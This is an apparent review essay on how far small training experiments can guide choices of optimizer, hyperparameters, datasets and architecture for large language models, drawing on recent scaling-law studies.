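Some reversals in optimizer rankings persist after careful tuning, so better tuning alone may not make small experiments reliable. In *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size*, Dang, Wen and Malladi (2026) trained a small language model on 1.7 billion tokens with five optimizers, retuning each one at every batch size they tested, from 128,000 to 2 million tokens. SOAP had the lowest loss at batch sizes up to 1 million tokens, but at 2 million it was third, with a loss 0.021 higher than Shampoo's. Muon's loss was 0.0035 lower than Shampoo's at 512,000 tokens and 0.0037 higher at 2 million.

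Their explanation is that a gradient from a small batch is a noisy estimate, and an optimizer that boosts the weak directions also boosts the noise in them. Larger batches reduce the noise, so stronger boosting helps. Dang and colleagues prove that this can happen in a simplified model of training. For a suitable problem and a batch of one example, plain gradient descent beats Newton's method, which rescales each direction by its curvature. Newton's method wins when the batch is as large as the whole data budget, even with the best settings for both.

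The reversals they highlight are among matrix optimizers, so none of them shows AdamW overtaking Muon. But developers usually raise the batch size as models grow, and a small experiment at a small batch size could lead them to pick the wrong optimizer, however well they tune it. Settings are also harder to transfer across batch sizes than across model widths. Dang and colleagues tried 216 rules for adjusting Muon's settings to the batch size in language models. The best overall kept the learning rate fixed and raised the weight decay in proportion to the batch size. On image classification, the best rule raised the learning rate in proportion to the square root of the batch size and left the weight decay unchanged.

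### After fine-tuning

The ranking of AdamW and Muon does clearly reverse when researchers measure fine-tuning results instead of pretraining loss. In *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, Li, Gai and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of 30 million to 600 million parameters with each optimizer, then fine-tuned them (trained them further on a narrower dataset). They scored each model on how well it learned the new material and how much of its original ability it lost.

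Muon had the lower pretraining loss throughout, although its lead shrank with model size, as Wen and colleagues had found. After fine-tuning, AdamW's models did better once pretraining had used enough data. On a set of mathematical questions and answers, this took 320 tokens per parameter for the smallest models but only 10 for the largest. A team that trained one of the largest models at the usual Chinchilla ratio of 20 would therefore have done better on this task with AdamW, despite its higher pretraining loss. The threshold varied between datasets but fell with model size on each.

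### Larger models and Kimi K2

Developers of much larger models have adopted Muon anyway. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, from NVIDIA, reports that Muon and SOAP consistently beat AdamW in models with up to 72 billion parameters (8 billion active per token). But at 72 billion parameters, the Muon run used twice AdamW's batch size, so comparing the two runs doesn't give a clean estimate of Muon's speedup. Khona and colleagues also trained 8-billion-parameter models in which every parameter is active, close to the size where Wen and colleagues' curves put AdamW ahead. They used at least a trillion tokens, several times the Chinchilla-optimal amount, and Wen and colleagues had found that Muon's speedup grows with data, so both results could be right.

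Muon can also be ahead of AdamW per token but behind in training time. *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) studied image-generation and related models with 1.3 billion to 15 billion parameters. Muon kept its advantage per step at every size, but AdamW reached the same intermediate losses in less wall-clock time. Wen and colleagues put Muon's extra computation at under 10% per step in a good implementation. That would take away little of a 1.4× speedup but could cancel most of a 1.1× one.

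The largest well-known model trained with Muon is Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained with a variant called MuonClip. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), K2 trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike, and the developers of GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 also chose Muon. This is strong evidence that Muon can train a very large model stably, but only an AdamW run of the same size could show whether it trained K2 better than AdamW would have. Wen and colleagues and Qiu and colleagues both cite K2 as a notable adoption of Muon, and neither group mentions such a run. The Kimi developers' published comparison, which found a speedup of about 2×, used models of 400 million to 1.5 billion parameters, the same range in which the other studies disagree.

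## What small experiments can decide about tuning, data and architecture

Poor tuning may explain much of the disagreement over Muon's lead, so anyone relying on small experiments needs to know how much tuning they require. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, make the strongest case so far that small models can guide the design of large ones. They think bad tuning led other researchers to conclude that scaling laws are unreliable when derived from models with fewer than about 100 million parameters.

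### How much tuning a small model needs

They fitted scaling laws to transformers with 4 million to 34 million parameters, then checked the forecasts on models with up to 268 million. At each size they randomly sampled seven hyperparameters from wide ranges, such as 0.00001 to 0.1 for the learning rate.

With the best of 4 settings kept at each size, no scaling law was visible. With the best of 16, a law still couldn't be fitted reliably. With 64, the law was clear but its forecasts were poor, and they became accurate only with 256. Other choices that researchers argue about, such as which parameters to count, made little difference.

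A short search fails because good settings are rare in small models. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the random settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Four random draws have about a 28% chance of including such a setting at the smaller size and a 73% chance at the larger one. Bad tuning raises a model's loss above its true curve by an unpredictable amount, and a few such points can hide the trend.

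A search this long is practical because the models are tiny. If data grows in proportion to model size, compute grows with the square of the size, so one run with a billion parameters takes as much compute as 1,024 runs with 34 million or 65,536 runs with 4 million. Trying 256 settings at each of the four sizes from 4 million to 34 million takes about a third of the compute of a single billion-parameter run.

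Lourie and colleagues conclude that developers should search thoroughly at small scale and can then adjust the settings lightly as models grow. But 0.1 bits per character is a loose standard, because Xin's two weight-decay rules, once tuned, differed by about 0.005 bits per byte, and a byte of English text is roughly a character. Large models may be easier to tune approximately, but a setting that counts as near the best by this standard can still be bad enough to reverse a close ranking.

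### Why a good fit can still extrapolate badly

Lourie and colleagues also fitted the scaling law several times to independent samples of their small runs. The curves agreed near the data but spread apart beyond it, because the estimates of the irreducible loss varied widely. At large enough scales, comparing two methods by their extrapolated losses amounts to comparing those estimates.

The further a forecast extrapolates, the more a measurement error affects it, even when the irreducible loss is known. Lourie and colleagues show this for a straight line fitted to the logarithms of model size and remaining loss (the part above the irreducible loss). Suppose a team measures four sizes, each double the last, and its measurement of the remaining loss at the largest size is off by 1%. By their formula, the forecast i doublings beyond that size is off by about (0.7 + 0.3i)%. If the largest model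 measured has 34 million parameters, the error is about 2.2% at a billion parameters (five doublings) and 5.2% at a trillion (fifteen doublings).

Their test case was an old dispute about where to put a transformer's normalization layers, which keep the values in the network within a reasonable range. Each block of a transformer adds its output to its input. The original 2017 design normalized after this addition, which is called post-norm. Pre-norm, which normalizes before the block's main computation, is easier to train, but researchers took nearly three years to settle on it.

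Lourie and colleagues trained pre-norm and post-norm models at 4 million, 34 million and 134 million parameters, and pre-norm scaled better over that range. Which design is predicted to win at larger scales depends on whether the fitted laws give each its own irreducible loss. If they do, the curves cross and post-norm eventually wins. If the designs share one irreducible loss, pre-norm stays ahead and its lead grows with compute. When the researchers fitted the laws to the two smaller sizes, both versions predicted the loss at the largest size about equally well, so the experiments gave no good reason to prefer either assumption. Volkova and colleagues' shared law for optimizers similarly ruled out some crossings by assumption.

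Lourie and colleagues choose pre-norm because it does better near the data, where the laws are most reliable, and because post-norm was harder to tune throughout. Their choice matches the field's, but they knew the field's choice in advance. A team testing a new design would have two such forecasts and no known answer to check them against. Post-norm may also have been undertuned, even though they tried about four times as many settings for it at the two smaller sizes.

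### Ranking datasets with small models

Lourie and colleagues limit their claim to changes in the model. When two models train on the same data and reach the same loss, they tend to have the same abilities, so loss is enough to compare them. This no longer holds when the data differs, which makes comparison harder. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) notes that loss on generic text is a poor guide to benchmark results, while small models' benchmark scores are noisy or no better than chance.

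In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) measured how often tests on small models identify the better of two datasets. They trained models on 25 datasets at 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and scored them on ten multiple-choice benchmarks. For every pair of datasets, they checked whether the one that gave better results with a small model also did so at 1 billion parameters. Comparisons at 150 million parameters were correct for about 80% of pairs and used roughly 2% of the larger model's compute.

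The 25 datasets form 300 pairs, so about 60 of these choices were wrong. Many were probably close calls. Even at 1 billion parameters, results from repeat runs on the same data had a standard deviation of up to 2 percentage points, so Magnusson and colleagues averaged three runs to decide the winner.

Magnusson and colleagues tried eight ways of fitting trends across several model sizes, and none made better decisions for the same compute than ranking the datasets at a single size. To them, this suggests that relatively few datasets change places between the small models and the target. But they also saw the measured trends cross frequently, and they found it hard to separate real crossings from noise. A fitted trend can in principle predict a crossing, whereas a ranking at one size can't show that one dataset is catching up with another. But fitting a trend also adds the extrapolation errors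 that Lourie and colleagues describe.

Scoring small models by the probability they give the right answer, rather than by whether they get the question right, helped more than curve fitting. This kind of score can separate a model that gives the right answer a probability of 20% from one that gives it 24%, even when both get the question wrong. With such scores, comparing small models that used 0.01% of the target's compute identified the better dataset more than 80% of the time on several benchmarks, including two programming tests. The change did not help on two mathematics benchmarks.

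### When the learning rate changes the winner

Magnusson and colleagues used the same training settings for every dataset at a given size. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) object that datasets should be compared at their best settings, because a developer would tune the final model to the dataset it chose. They trained a 125-million-parameter model on the public dataset DCLM and on a version with stricter removal of duplicate text. DCLM gave the better model at one common learning rate, but the stricter version gave the better model at a slightly higher rate.

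They explain the reversal by looking at a single training step. With learning rate η, the validation loss changes by approximately

Δ = −η · a + ½ · η² · k

The first-order term depends on a, which measures how well the update from the training data aligns with the direction that lowers the validation loss. The second-order term depends on k, which measures how sharply the validation loss curves upward along that step. At a very low learning rate, the η² term is negligible, so the dataset with the larger a lowers the validation loss more. At a higher rate, a larger k can outweigh that advantage.

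In a made-up example, dataset A has a = 1.0 and k = 4, and dataset B has a = 0.9 and k = 2.

| Learning rate | Fall in loss, A | Fall in loss, B | Better dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0098 | 0.0089 | A |
| 0.1 | 0.080 | 0.080 | Tie |
| 0.2 | 0.120 | 0.140 | B |

Wang and colleagues therefore recommend training the small models with a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual. They tested this on 23 data recipes that differed in sources, filtering and removal of duplicates. The small models had 70 million to 125 million parameters, and the larger target model was tuned separately for each recipe. At standard learning rates, the rank correlation between small and large models was below 0.75, where 1 means they rank the recipes identically. At very low rates, it rose above 0.92 for all three families of small model. Choosing recipes at the standard rate could raise the large model's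 validation loss by more than 0.25, about four times the gap between tuned AdamW and Muon on Qiu, Chen and colleagues' smallest model.

The method also needs few runs. Trying 256 settings for each of 23 recipes would take 5,888 runs at a single model size, while one low-rate run per recipe takes 23. The resulting models are undertrained, so their losses are useful only for ranking.

It is less clear what the ranking measures. Wang and colleagues say that a very low learning rate mostly reveals how closely the training data resembles the validation text. Ten of the 23 recipes mix sources from the Pile, the collection that also supplied the validation text, so they may have been easier to rank. The method also improved rankings on most of the benchmarks, so resemblance to the Pile probably isn't the whole explanation. But a dataset that becomes valuable only late in training could still rank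 too low, and none of the target models had more than about a billion parameters.

### Checking the whole loss curve

A team can tune its small models well and still scale the settings badly, as happened with constant weight decay in Xiao's runs. Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, found a possible early warning in the loss curve, the record of a model's loss over the course of training. They rescale each curve as

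ℓ(x) = (L(x · t\*) − L₀) / (L(t\*) − L₀)

where t\* is the length of the run, x is the fraction completed and L₀ is the irreducible loss. If a model's loss is 1.5 above the irreducible level halfway through and 1.2 above it at the end, then ℓ(0.5) is 1.25. Every rescaled curve ends at 1.

When they trained each model for its compute-optimal length, the rescaled curves from all sizes nearly coincided. They call this collapse. With a decaying learning rate, the rescaled curves of different models differed less for much of training than the unscaled curves of one model trained with different random seeds.

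A simple scaling law explains why this happens at a constant learning rate. Suppose that L = L₀ + t^(−μ) + p^(−ν) for t tokens and p parameters, leaving out constant multipliers. Compute-optimal training keeps the two power-law terms in the fixed ratio r = ν/μ at the end of every run. The model size p then cancels out, leaving

ℓ(x) = (r · x^(−μ) + 1) / (r + 1)

If the scaling rule is wrong, the terms no longer stay in proportion and the curves separate. To test this, Qiu and colleagues replaced muP's learning rates with one constant rate at every width. At small widths the final losses under the two rules were nearly identical, but the rescaled curves had already separated. Xiao's first comparison lacked this kind of warning, since its two learning-rate rules gave nearly the same final losses on small models.

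But they ran this test on simple seven-layer networks learning an artificial task. Their transformers had only about 10 million to 80 million parameters and learned to predict chess moves and small computer-generated images. The team describes the work as a small-scale proof of concept.

In *Scaling with Collapse*, Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) extended this work to language models with 300 million to 3.9 billion parameters, changing width, depth, batch size and weight decay together. The loss curves still collapsed onto a common curve. In a 1.8-billion-parameter run, a departure from that curve revealed a numerical fault well before the ordinary loss curve showed a problem. *Abra* (2026) reports the same pattern in image-generation models.

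Collapse is more useful for detecting inconsistent scaling than for choosing a method. Bergsma and colleagues found that it requires every model size to have the same learning-rate schedule, the same number of tokens per parameter and the same fading time as a share of the run. A team that used an equally poor fading time at every size could presumably still get collapse. And even if two methods both show collapse, their losses may fall at different rates as compute grows, so there could still be a crossover.

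### Architectures whose advantage grows

Small experiments can also identify the better option but badly underestimate how much the choice will matter. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older network that processes text one token at a time and keeps a memory of what came before. They trained transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of similar size, then calculated how much compute each needed to reach the same loss.

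The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at a loss of 3.4 above the irreducible level, and 29 times as efficient at 2.5 above it. The advantage grew because the transformer's loss falls faster as compute increases.

Gundlach and colleagues extend these curves to the compute of leading models in 2023 and estimate a 352-fold gain from replacing the LSTM with an early transformer. This estimate is much less certain than the measured gains because it assumes 1.3 × 10^22 operations, while a Chinchilla-optimal run of their largest transformer would take about 10^17. They also warn that few researchers have studied how to scale LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap or change its trend.

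Most of the smaller improvements, by contrast, depended little on scale. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" transformer by undoing later changes to the activation function, normalization, position encoding and learning-rate schedule. The modern version was more efficient, but as compute grew, the two improved at nearly the same rate. The effect of choosing Adam over plain gradient descent also depended little on scale. A team that measures a modest gain from such a change on a small model may therefore get a similar gain on a large one.

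The evidence for any single component is weaker, because Gundlach and colleagues compared scaling for the four changes together, not for each one. If one change became more valuable with scale and another less, the effects could cancel. Normalization may be a component whose value changes with scale, since Lourie and colleagues found that pre-norm's lead grows with compute if both designs have the same irreducible loss. Gains also overlap, so a team should test its chosen changes together. On small models, multiplying the separate effects of all the changes since the LSTM predicted a 21.7-fold improvement, but the changes together gave only 7.9-fold.

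The transformer result gives a developer with a limited budget a reason to look at how an advantage changes with scale, as well as how large it is. A new architecture with a small but growing lead could be worth more than a component with a larger, constant one. Gundlach and colleagues also raise the possibility that some methods hurt small models and help large ones, as Xiao had warned. The transformer did not show this pattern in their experiments, since it was already well ahead at the easiest loss target.
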